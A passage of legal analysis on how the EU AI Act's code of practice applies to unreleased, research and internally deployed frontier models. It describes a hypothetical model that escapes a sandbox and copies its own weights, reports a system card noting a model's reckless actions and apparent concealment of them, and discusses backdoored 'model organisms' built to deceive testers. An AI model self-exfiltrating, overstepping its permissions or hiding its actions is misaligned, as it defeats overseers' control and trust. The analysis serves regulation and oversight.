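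Companies may find it harder to detect incidents before release. Measure 9.1 relies largely on outside sources, such as user feedback, media and police reports, and warnings from businesses that build on the model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office met signatories in July 2026 and presented ways to learn about risks from how people use models after deployment. A model without customers generates almost none of this information, so the company must depend on its own logs, security staff and engineers.

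### A model that copies its own weights

Suppose testers are running the model in a sandbox on day 70 when it finds a flaw in the software. It reaches the company's store of weights and copies them to a rented computer outside the company. Security staff notice the transfer on day 72, and on day 74 the company finds signs in the logs that the model was responsible. Nobody has used the copy, and there is no visible harm to anyone.

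Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The copying of the weights has not yet led to any of these outcomes. The company could argue that the loss of secrecy is harm to property, but the weights are intact and the definition does not mention theft.

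This gives the company an argument against reporting. Article 3 defines "serious incident", so under the chapter's glossary the Act's definition prevails. On that view, the five-day deadline applies only when a cybersecurity breach also leads to one of the four outcomes. The deadline would still have some purpose, because it would speed up reports of cyberattacks that cause serious damage.

The European Commission rejects this reading in its answers to common questions about the Act. It considers that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, including "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", because of their possible implications for the duties to manage systemic risk and protect the model. For all other incidents, it applies the four outcomes in Article 3(49) to models as well as systems.

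The Commission's position makes practical sense, since a report made only after someone had used the stolen weights would often come too late. It fits the text less well, because it adds a fifth kind of incident to a closed list, and a court might not accept it. But the company should still report the theft, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance and Measure 9.3 names exfiltration. Not reporting would clearly break the company's promise under the code, but a breach of the Act would be harder to establish, especially before release.

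The five days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, so it is safer to count from day 74 than to wait for proof. The first report would then be due by day 79, and a second within four weeks of that, by day 107. If the company resolved the incident on day 110, its final report would be due by day 170, which is 50 days after the planned release. The AI Office might therefore receive the full analysis of the cause only once the model was on sale. The company could not wait that long, because it must take the incident into account in the full assessment before release.

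The result would be much the same if the model had copied its weights only to another computer inside the company. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from their secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor, so the weights do not have to leave the company. Models less capable than an open one are exempt from the security commitment, but not from Commitment 9.

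### Near misses

If the sandbox had held and the model had never reached the weights, this would have been a near miss, which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to report an event that is only a near miss. The table shows how small differences in the same event change what the AI Office receives.

| What the model does on day 70 | Likely classification | What the AI Office receives |
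|---|---|---|
| Tries to reach the weights, but the sandbox stops it | Near miss | No separate report |
| Gains access to the stored weights but copies nothing | Exfiltration, on the glossary's definition | First report within five days |
| Copies the weights to an outside computer | Exfiltration | First report within five days |
| Copies itself out and permanently disables part of a power grid | Serious incident under Article 3(49) | First report within two days |

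The company must still consider near misses when it identifies systemic risks, and a sufficiently worrying one calls for a review of the Framework or an update to an existing Model Report. A later incident report may also include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. If the attempt on day 70 took place during an evaluation and was important for understanding the risk, the company would have to include the record of it in the Model Report on day 120. The AI Office would then learn of the attempt 50 days after it happened, or never if the company cancelled the release.

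This is a weakness in the chapter, because a blocked escape attempt can be the best early warning of a successful one. The drafters recognised the value of early evidence, explaining in recital (j) that relevant information is often scattered and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. The code therefore requires the company to keep records before anything goes wrong, but doesn't require it to share them.

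### Records and staff who report risks

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety mitigations and the systems that contain it, and gives them to the AI Office on request. It must also keep track of its key decisions about risk. If the company decided on day 19 to continue training because only its testers could run the model, the Office could later ask for evidence of that decision.

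The company must keep the detailed descriptions for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. If it never markets the model, this period never starts, and the measure sets no other minimum. The company must keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later, so that period can start without a market release.

The AI Office needs to know which records to request, and employees may be the first to tell it. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a "healthy risk culture" among those responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure's examples include internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy.

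Another example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and poor performance reviews. The measure does not limit this to released models, so it could cover an engineer who reported the blocked escape attempt on day 71. But the drafters listed it as an *indicator* of a healthy culture, which is weaker than a direct promise. An engineer facing dismissal would do better to rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, which the chapter does not affect.

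### Models that never reach the market

Suppose the company cancels the release on day 110 and keeps the model for its own research. If the model is still in scope, the AI Office should already have the compute estimate and the revised forecast, and it should hear about any serious incident. But the company would not have to submit a Model Report, so the Office would not routinely learn the model's test scores, its safeguards, which attackers the company's security can withstand, how many employees use the model, what tools it has, or why the company considers the risks acceptable.

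The AI Office could learn some of this from reports on the company's other models. If the company used the cancelled model to generate training data for a product, it would have to describe that data in the product's Model Report. If it planned to use the cancelled model to improve the product over the next six months, it should mention this in the outline of its plans. These passages would explain how the product was developed, but would not have to assess the cancelled model's own risks. A company with no model on the EU market would not have to provide even this information.

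The AI Office can also learn about unreleased models informally. The European Commission expects "proactive reporting" from providers of systemic-risk models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies since 2025 and expects these to intensify after August 2026. If a model has no Model Report, the company decides what to volunteer about it in these discussions, unless the Office already knows enough to ask.

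## Research models that are never released

A signatory must send the AI Office a notice or incident report about an unreleased model only if the safety chapter covers that model. Samwald and colleagues use "model" to mean a systemic-risk model, which must first be a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) of the Act excludes some research models from the general-purpose category, so none of the chapter's commitments apply to them, however capable they are.

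### The exclusion for models not yet on the market

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion can hardly cover every model in development, because Article 52 requires companies to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models that they are still training. Read literally, it would cover every model before its release, even one that a company will start selling next month, and companies would have no systemic-risk models to report during training.

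The exclusion could instead cover only the period before release for models that later reach the market, and not models that never do. But the law would then treat a pure experiment more strictly than a future product, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

Recital 97 offers a more sensible limit, describing the excluded models as those used before market placement "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". On this reading, a company would lose the exclusion if its lawyers also used the model to draft contracts. The word "sole" does not appear in the article, but the Court of Justice accepts that a recital can help to interpret a rule, as Pistillo notes. Even without the exclusion, the company becomes the model's provider only if it places the model on the market, though using it in-house might count as doing so.

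The European Commission's rough test for general-purpose models does not depend on a model's purpose, but research models did influence its threshold. The Commission first proposed 10^22 operations of training computation, then raised the figure to 10^23 because universities and other non-commercial groups had trained several of its examples below 10^23 only for research. It considered those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold helps academics, but not a company that trains a research model with a hundred times that much computation.

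### One pre-training run, one model

The research exclusion matters less for a model that comes from the same pre-training run as a product. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider later develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Once customers in the EU can use one version, that model is on the market, and the provider can no longer easily argue that another version is still at the stage "before" market placement. The chapter therefore arguably covers unreleased versions of a marketed model, but arguably not a model from a separate run that never reaches the market.

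The Commission settled on this rule late. Under its consultation paper, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the final guidelines, only another company's modifications can create one, usually when they use more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5×10^25 operations, and someone then trains it further with 2×10^25, or 40% of the original amount. A customer who does the extra training probably becomes the provider of a new model, but if the developer does it, there is still only one model.

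Companies could use Recital 97 to argue against this rule, because it states that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" without specifying by whom. A company could therefore describe its unreleased fine-tuned version as a new model that has never been on the market. The European Commission relies on the same sentence only for modifications by other companies, but a court could disagree, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind it. Signatories, however, have agreed to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so the argument would help a company more against a fine than against an accusation of breaking the code.

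The chapter's glossary supports the Commission's approach. Samwald and colleagues recognise that one model can have many versions, with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. None of them has to be on sale. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory, so a version that thousands of employees rely on could count as widely used even if no customer has seen it.

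A company can avoid the same-model rule by starting a separate training run. That run would have to start from scratch, because further training of existing weights probably counts as part of the old model's lifecycle. In the earlier example, a second run of the same size would occupy 50,000 chips for 29 days, which is a lot of computing to use just to avoid a few duties. But a company that already planned to train several large models would need no extra computing.

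### Checkpoints and versions without safety training

The company in the example saves a checkpoint on day 14.5, halfway through pre-training. When the company releases the finished model on day 120, the checkpoint is an earlier stage of a marketed model. The Commission does not treat different stages of development as different models, so the checkpoint falls under the chapter.

Including earlier versions of a model rarely adds much to the risk assessment, because the finished version usually poses the same risks to a greater degree. The exception is when the company later removes an ability, for example by training the model so that it can no longer explain how to make a pathogen. The earlier checkpoint is then more dangerous, and an assessment that ignored it would be incomplete.

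If the company abandoned the run on day 4, training would have used about 6.9×10^24 operations, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to the model. If the company stopped after the model had crossed the threshold, the checkpoint would be in much the same position as a finished model whose release the company cancels.

The case for including a version without safety training is stronger. Developers often call such a version "helpful-only", because it is meant to answer any request, including dangerous ones. They keep it for testing and do not sell it. The glossary expressly includes the least safeguarded counterparts of the most advanced versions, so a company cannot assess only the version its customers see.

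Under Measure 3.5, once a model is on the market, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, even if that version is never released to the public. They must also get access to its written reasoning where available. The company can choose different evaluators and security measures for this version than for the public one. It does not have to provide this access if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for the risk in question.

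### A large model that teaches a smaller one

A company might train a very large model that is too expensive to offer to customers, and use it only to generate training data for a smaller product. How much the AI Office learns about the large model (the "teacher") may depend on how the company counts the computation used to create the small one.

Suppose the teacher has a trillion weights and took about 10^26 operations to train. It writes 3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and the company uses them as part of the 10 trillion tokens on which it trains a product with 100 billion weights. The European Commission suggests estimating the computation for training as 6 × weights × tokens. A common rule of thumb for generating text is 2 × weights × tokens. That gives:

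- Training the product: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 operations.
- Generating the teacher's text: 2 × 10^12 × (3×10^12) = 6×10^24 operations.

Under the Commission's counting rules, the second figure counts toward the product's total only if the text is not publicly accessible, and the 10^26 operations used to train the teacher do not count. The table shows how the total changes with the company's choices.

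| | Text stays private | Company publishes the text | Half as much text, kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the product | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| Generating the text | 6×10^24 | Not counted | 3×10^24 |
| Training the teacher | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Total for the product | 1.2×10^25 | 6×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
| Presumed systemic-risk model | Yes | No | No |

Publishing the text would give competitors useful training material, so few companies would do it just to stay below the threshold. More realistically, a company could halve the amount of text and use ordinary data to make up the difference. In the first column, the company must submit a Model Report that describes the product's training data, and the AI Office can ask where the data came from. In the other two, it may not have to submit a Model Report on either model, although the teacher used ten times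 the threshold. The product could still qualify as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

It is less clear whether the teacher itself falls under the chapter. A teacher from its own pre-training run is better seen as a separate model, because the Commission's rules on computation allow for a parent model that is different from the model in question. If the teacher and product were always one model, it would also make little sense to ignore nearly all the computation behind their abilities. The Commission does mention distillation as one reason for understanding "model" broadly, which might suggest treating the two as one model.

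That leaves the teacher outside the chapter unless the company has placed it on the market in some other way. The Commission's examples of market placement include using a model for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". The company's product could not exist in its present form without the teacher, so the Commission could argue that this covers the teacher. The company could reply that it had finished using the teacher before it had a product to provide.

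### Models built only for science

Article 2(6) separately exempts AI systems and models, including their output, from the whole Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service.

Pistillo reads this exemption as covering only models that the developer built for scientific research and uses for nothing else. On this reading, a company cannot exempt a commercial model by lending it to a team of biologists. Recital 25 supports this interpretation, because under it any other AI system that people may use for research remains subject to the Act. Recital 109 is broader, referring to people who "develop *or* use" models for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that a recital cannot widen an exemption beyond the wording of the article.

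Some cases remain unclear even on the narrow reading. For example, a company might build a system around a general-purpose model purely for scientific experiments. Pistillo suggests that the system might qualify for the exemption even if the model does not, because Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models. The exemption probably ends on public release, because a company is unlikely to release a model to everyone solely for science. Pistillo cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who made this point about large generative models in 2023.

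The harder problem is defining "scientific", which the Act does not do. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which Article 2(8) exempts only until the resulting system or model reaches the market or enters service. Much of the work at an AI company could fit either description. For example, a new training method may be both an important discovery about machine learning and the basis of a future product.

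### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, to separate scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH also treats the two differently and, unlike the AI Act, defines both. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research covers the development of a product or the further development of a substance, and can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

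Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, one of scale and one of purpose. Scientific AI research would take place in controlled conditions and at the scale of a laboratory, and it would not aim to improve the abilities of AI models, the company's products or its training methods. He gives mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, as an example. In one such project, OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made their calculations easier to follow. Research on making better use of chips would be product-oriented.

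Pistillo acknowledges that the test of scale has an obvious weakness, because some of the world's largest research projects are plainly scientific. Examples include the Human Brain Project and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the collider had about 3,000 authors. If scale decided the matter, a very large model built only to study the brain could lose the exemption, although the EU wants to encourage such research. AI also has no natural unit of scale like the tonne. A court could use training compute, but nothing in Article 2(6) suggests a figure.

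The idea of controlled conditions transfers better to AI. In chemicals law, it means procedures that minimise or control people's exposure to a substance and the risks from it. For AI, it could mean a sealed environment, a short list of authorised users and no connection to the company's other systems. This test would depend on how a model is contained rather than on its size, so even a small model could fail if it had internet access.

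Purpose alone does not settle the question either. What researchers learn about how models work may help a company train its next model, even if they had no such plan. Pistillo cites Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who point out that a single project can have both scientific and practical applications. The chemicals analogy helps sort clear cases, but a court does not have to borrow definitions from a law on a different subject.

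In a 2025 article that Pistillo cites, Michèle Finck compares the exemption with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is another possible guide to what "scientific research" means. A recital of the GDPR interprets the term broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If the term had the same meaning in the AI Act, much of the work at a commercial AI laboratory could count as scientific research. But the GDPR relaxes only some of its rules for researchers, whereas Article 2(6) exempts whatever it covers from the whole AI Act. That is a good reason to read the term more narrowly in the AI Act.

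Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than they might expect, and that the resulting paperwork could hold back science. The trade-press article *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that unclear rules on testing in real-world conditions could both help some organisations avoid the law and obstruct legitimate research by others. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU portal, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on using the exemptions.

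These concerns matter less for the safety chapter than for the Act as a whole. A university group that trains a modest model uses far fewer than 10^25 operations, so it has no duties under the chapter, however "scientific" is defined. The companies that can afford the largest training runs would gain most from a broad exemption here.

### A small model built to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes build a fault into a model to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. They call such a model a "model organism". Pistillo describes examples in which researchers gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and checked whether safety training removed it, or gave a model a secret objective and tested whether auditors could find it.

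A small model organism trained from scratch is the most likely to qualify for the scientific exemption. Researchers build it for one experiment, keep it in the laboratory and do not plan to use it to improve a product. They hardly need the exemption for the safety chapter, since the model would normally be below the compute threshold.

The exemption matters more if the researchers start with the company's best commercial model and train a copy to deceive its testers. Under the same-model rule, the copy is a version of the marketed model with its safeguards deliberately weakened. The researchers could argue that they developed this version solely for science, and that an article of the Act outweighs the Commission's guidelines. But almost all the copy's abilities come from a training run the company carried out to make a product, so it is difficult to describe the copy as "specifically developed"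 for science.

The chapter itself poses another problem for the researchers' argument, because Samwald and colleagues list model organisms among the methods a company can use to evaluate a model before release. If the company builds a deceptive copy to check whether its tests would catch deception in a product, the work is useful science but also part of preparing the product for sale, so it would fail the "sole purpose" test. The same experiment could qualify if researchers ran it on an unrelated small model to answer a general question.

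### A finished model whose release is cancelled

If the company in the example cancels its release on day 110, before any version of the model has reached the market, the scientific exemption does not apply, because the company developed the model to sell it. Cancelling the release does not change that purpose.

The exclusion in Article 3(63) is more promising for the company. If it keeps the model only for experiments, it can argue that the model is still in research or development before being placed on the market. The company also has not placed the model on the market, the step that would make it the model's provider. The Commission's approach to models in training depends on whether the developer intends to place them on the market, so it offers little help after the cancellation, when the company no longer intends to do so.

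The Commission could answer that the duties began when the model crossed the threshold and that cancelling the release does not erase them. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility for poor risk management during training by deciding at the last moment not to sell the model. This argument is stronger for the 104 days before the cancellation than for the period after it. For later conduct, the Commission would need to show that the model was placed on the market in some other way, or read "provider" more broadly than the Act's definition supports. If the company treats the model as still covered by the chapter, its promise to protect the model's weights until they are deleted continues to apply.

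The position changes again if the company later releases something derived from the cancelled model's weights. In the Commission's view, releasing even a cheaper, fine-tuned version would also place the original on the market, because both come from the same pre-training run. A product trained on the cancelled model's answers, without using its weights, would be closer to the teacher example. Two products that look alike to customers could therefore have different consequences for the unreleased model.

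### Duties of the company as a whole

Some of the chapter's duties apply to the company as a whole. A company with at least one systemic-risk model within the chapter must have a Framework and assign responsibility for risk, and these duties continue if it cancels another model. The table shows how a research model that falls outside the definition can still affect what a signatory must do.

| Duty | Attached to | Possible effect of an excluded research model |
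|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Each covered model | Experiments on the research model may provide evidence about the covered one |
| Protection of weights | Each covered model | The company must guard covered weights against the research model |
| Model Report | Each covered model placed on the market | The report describes training data that the research model produced |
| Framework | The company | New findings may require a review |
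| Responsibility for risk | The company | The head of research may be responsible for related risks |

When signatories create their Framework under Measure 1.1, they must consider the models they are developing or using as well as those they offer to customers. But "models" means the same here as in the rest of the chapter, so the measure does not automatically cover a research model that the Act excludes. A company that wanted to leave its experiments out of the Framework could rely on the definitions that keep them out of the other commitments.

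A company may have to review its Framework because of what it learns from a research model, even if that model needs no assessment of its own. Suppose a small model organism shows that a common form of safety training hides deception instead of removing it, and the company uses that training on its products. The company would then have reason to believe that its safeguards are materially less effective than it thought, which is one of the chapter's examples of when to review the Framework.

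Under Commitment 8, a signatory is presumed to meet Measure 8.1 if, among other things, it makes executives who run risk-producing activities responsible for managing the risks from its models. Samwald and colleagues give the head of research as an example, and expect managers of particular research areas to share the responsibility. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor this risk management, and must not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body oversees the arrangements, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether they are adequate.

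The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this measure and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. A company that follows the measure will have people responsible for risk before it decides which models to sell. Their formal responsibility covers systemic-risk models, so the company would have to extend it voluntarily to a research model outside that definition. Doing so would be sensible if the same managers already supervise both kinds of model, and it would avoid arguments about which models count each time a project changes direction.

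## Internal use of models as agents

AI companies often use their newest models internally before making them available to customers. Many of these models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a code editor and access to the company's computers. Whether the safety chapter covers this work depends on whether in-house use can count as placing a model on the market.

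### What companies do with unreleased models

The best evidence of internal use before release comes from system cards, in which companies describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Pistillo collects several examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stage of training, and the number of staff using the model grew over time. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release, and OpenAI's staff used a version of GPT-5.5 that was not yet final.

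In a May 2026 report covering February and March, METR estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes a more recent case that fits this estimate, in which Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Two months is less time than it takes to write a law, but longer than the whole pre-training run in the earlier example.

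Some of this work helps to build the next model. Pistillo notes that Anthropic uses existing Claude models in developing later ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models it runs on. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

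Companies also supervise their models less as they come to trust them. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic found the model reliable enough to use "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models. On rare occasions, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Outsiders cannot check these observations, which a company made about its own product. But the company had little reason to exaggerate the failures, and they happened while its own staff were using the model, before any customer had access.

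### Where the safety chapter mentions in-house use

The chapter defines "use" to include use by the signatory, so the promise in Measure 4.2 to proceed only if the risks are acceptable covers a company's own agents. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, along with several features of a typical in-house agent: access to tools and computing power, little human oversight, and interaction with other AI systems. The concern about automated research comes from the Act, which mentions models "training other models" as a possible systemic risk in recital 110.

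Measure 3.5 has the most specific requirements for how a company must monitor its own agents. It requires post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects while the model is on the market. A signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. The chapter does not define "deploy", but Article 3(4) of the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A company whose engineers use an in-house coding agent fits that definition.

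The monitoring has three purposes:

- to find out whether the risks might have become unacceptable;
- to show whether the Model Report needs an update;
- to improve the company's forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers, for which it must use its "best efforts".

In-house agents are a good source for all three. If experiments that used to take the company's researchers a week now take agents a day, the company's logs of that work are direct evidence on research automation. The measure's suggested methods include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and monitoring written reasoning that outsiders cannot see. A material change in how the company uses a model, such as putting a released model in charge of training its successor, is also a reason to update the Model Report.

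But the monitoring duty starts only when the company places the model on the market. In the running example, all staff get access on day 75 and customers on day 120. Measure 3.5 does not require the company to monitor the model's work during those 45 days, although the duties to run lighter tests and maintain safeguards throughout the lifecycle may lead it to do so. The monitoring duty ends when the company retires the model from the market, even if its engineers keep using it.

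The measure's rules on outside evaluators are narrower still, because they cover only the most capable version on the market and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. If the company's engineers use a more capable version that customers cannot get, the evaluators have no right to see it.

These provisions show that the drafters wanted to cover in-house use, but the provisions cannot make an unreleased model subject to the Act. If anything, the repeated phrase "making available on the market, and/or use" suggests that the drafters saw in-house use and market placement as different things.

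### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

The Act's fullest treatment of in-house use is in recital 97, which deals with it in three steps:

1. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and markets that system or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
2. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
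3. Systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do.

The Commission's 2024 question-and-answer paper, *General FAQ*, combined the last two steps by adding a third condition to the exception, that the model must not be a systemic-risk model. On this reading, the exception is irrelevant to the safety chapter, which covers only systemic-risk models.

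The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not repeat the third condition. Their examples of market placement include a model "used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service", or for internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. The example covers all general-purpose models and does not separately mention those with systemic risk. The Commission's later page on the guidelines, *General FAQ*, uses almost the same words.

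The omission is weak evidence that the Commission has changed its mind and would now let a company use even a systemic-risk model for non-essential internal work without that use counting as placing it on the market. The Commission was giving examples, not a complete list, and it instructs readers to interpret them in line with recital 97, which still has its sentence on systemic-risk models. A company could make a better argument from the word "relevant" in that sentence. It could say that the sentence preserves whatever obligations already apply to a systemic-risk model, and does not make a model count as placed on the market when it otherwise would not.

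If the third condition no longer applies, much depends on the meaning of "essential", which neither the recital nor the guidelines define. The table applies the 2025 wording to invented examples.

| In-house use | Essential to a product or service? | Affects people's rights? | Market placement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | No | Not normally | No |
| Screening job applicants in Paris | No | Yes | Yes |
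| Detecting attacks on the servers behind a chatbot | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Writing most of the code for a product | Yes, if the company could not maintain the product otherwise | Not normally | Probably |
| Running experiments for the next model | Disputed | Not normally | Unclear |

The last row matters most for loss of control. A company could say that research on a future model is not essential to any product it provides today. The Commission could answer that an AI company cannot stay in business without new models, so the research is part of providing its service. It also matters how much the company relies on its agents. If its researchers could run the same experiments in twice the time without the agents, the agents are useful but hardly essential. Once the company has reorganised its research around them and no longer has enough people to do the work, it is much harder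 to call them optional, and that reliance alone could bring the model under the Act.

### Pistillo's argument from integration

Pistillo argues that most in-house use of frontier models already falls under the first step of recital 97. The argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface. It runs as follows:

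1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service". Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company can therefore put a system into service without having any customers.
2. A model is of little use as an agent until the company connects it to tools, data and computing power and gives it permission to act. Once the company has done that, it has an AI system.
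3. When the company's staff in the EU start using the system for its intended purpose, the company has put it into service.
4. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
5. The company is now the provider of a model on the EU market, and Article 55 applies if it is a systemic-risk model.

On this argument, a model stays outside the Act until release only if the company has not built it into any working system, which is true of few useful models.

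Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes use in the provider's own business. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context", and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation expressly covers goods for use in a trader's own business. He finds this argument less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The deforestation regulation may even count against it, since it shows that EU legislators can explicitly include a company's own use when they want to.

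Pistillo argues that the Act would be inconsistent if it covered in-house systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because it would regulate companies' weaker in-house tools and leave out the strongest. This is less odd than it sounds because, as the Commission's 2024 paper explains, the rules for systems depend on what people use them for, while those for models apply whatever the use. The Act may impose few duties for an in-house system with an ordinary purpose anyway.

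The integration argument would change the timetable of the code considerably. In the example, the company would place its model on the market on day 75, when all staff get access, and not on day 120:

| Step | If market placement is on day 120 | If market placement is on day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for a first Framework under the two-week rule | Day 106 | Day 61 |
| Start of a full assessment lasting 20 business days | Day 92 | Day 47 |
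| Model Report due | Day 120 | Day 75 |
| Monitoring under Measure 3.5 begins | Day 120 | Day 75 |

This would close most of the gaps described above, because the AI Office would get a Model Report before staff began to rely on the model. It would also be awkward to carry out, because post-training in the example ends on day 85. The company would have to assess an unfinished model and then update its report as the model changed. Companies could therefore argue that the code's drafters did not have such a timetable in mind.

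### Objections to treating in-house use as market placement

The most obvious objection is that a company isn't supplying a market when its own engineers use its model. Article 3(10) requires "supply" for distribution or use "on the Union market", whereas Article 3(11), on putting a system into service, refers only to use "in the Union". Legislators therefore had a phrase that suited in-house use, but they applied it only to systems, not to models. Pistillo acknowledges the difficulty and calls the question open. By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models.

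The integration argument is weakest where it relies on the recital instead of the definition. A recital may help to interpret a rule, but Pistillo rejects a broad exemption for scientists on the principle that a recital cannot depart from the articles. Companies can use that principle against him. If a provider sells a chatbot, the recital only clarifies that selling the system also supplies the model inside it. But if only the provider's own staff use the system, nobody else receives anything, so the recital would be adding a new kind of market placement.

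The Commission would answer that the recital needs an exception for purely internal processes only if in-house use can sometimes count. This is a good argument about what legislators intended, but it does not fully solve the problem, because both the rule and the exception are in a recital and not in any article.

Companies could also rely on the Act's research exclusions. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, and an agent that runs AI experiments is, in ordinary English, "used for research". Discussing Article 2(8), Pistillo usefully distinguishes research *on* a model before anyone deploys it, which that provision covers, from research *by* a model already at work, which it does not. The wording of Article 3(63) supports this distinction less well. But its exclusion also ends with market placement, so how long it lasts depends on the same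 dispute. If building a model into a working in-house system places it on the market, the exclusion ends at that point. Otherwise, it may continue for as long as the model does only research.

Even if Pistillo is right, the company needs to know when testing stops and service starts. Anthropic gave out its snapshots of Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation", which covers both. Article 3(11) helps because it refers to first use for the system's intended purpose. Engineers who try to make a coding agent fail are testing it, while those who fix the company's software with it are using it for its purpose, even if they also report its mistakes. In the example, the testers who give the model internet access on day 60 could still be testing it, but by day 75 the company could hardly claim that its whole staff was doing so.

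The last limit is geographic, because a model must be placed on the EU market or a system put into service for one's own use "in the Union". Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret these words, but gives access by staff in a company's EU offices as an example of such use. A model that runs on servers in the United States for engineers based there meets neither test.

### Four kinds of in-house use

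The texts are fairly clear about a company's released models and their variants, but much less clear about a separate model that never reaches customers. The table assumes that the company has signed the code and that each model is above the compute threshold.

| What the company uses in-house | Does the safety chapter apply? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market | Yes | None of substance |
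| An unreleased version of that model | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Whether a fine-tuned version can be a new model |
| A separate, unreleased model used by staff in the EU | Probably | Whether a recital can turn in-house use into market placement |
| The same separate model, used only abroad to build products sold in the EU | Probably not | Whether its work is "essential" to those products |

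A company that uses its own released model as an agent is already the model's provider, regardless of recital 97. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply, because the company also sells the model. The definition of "use" has no geographical limit, so if the model is on sale in Europe, the company must take account of what its agents do in San Francisco, as long as the risks could reach the EU.

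Suppose that on day 150, a month after release, engineers start using an unreleased version that further training has made much better at research. Under the Commission's same-model rule, the chapter covers that version from the first day. Measure 3.5 also applies, because the model is on the market even though this version is not, and the company must monitor the systems in which it deploys the model.

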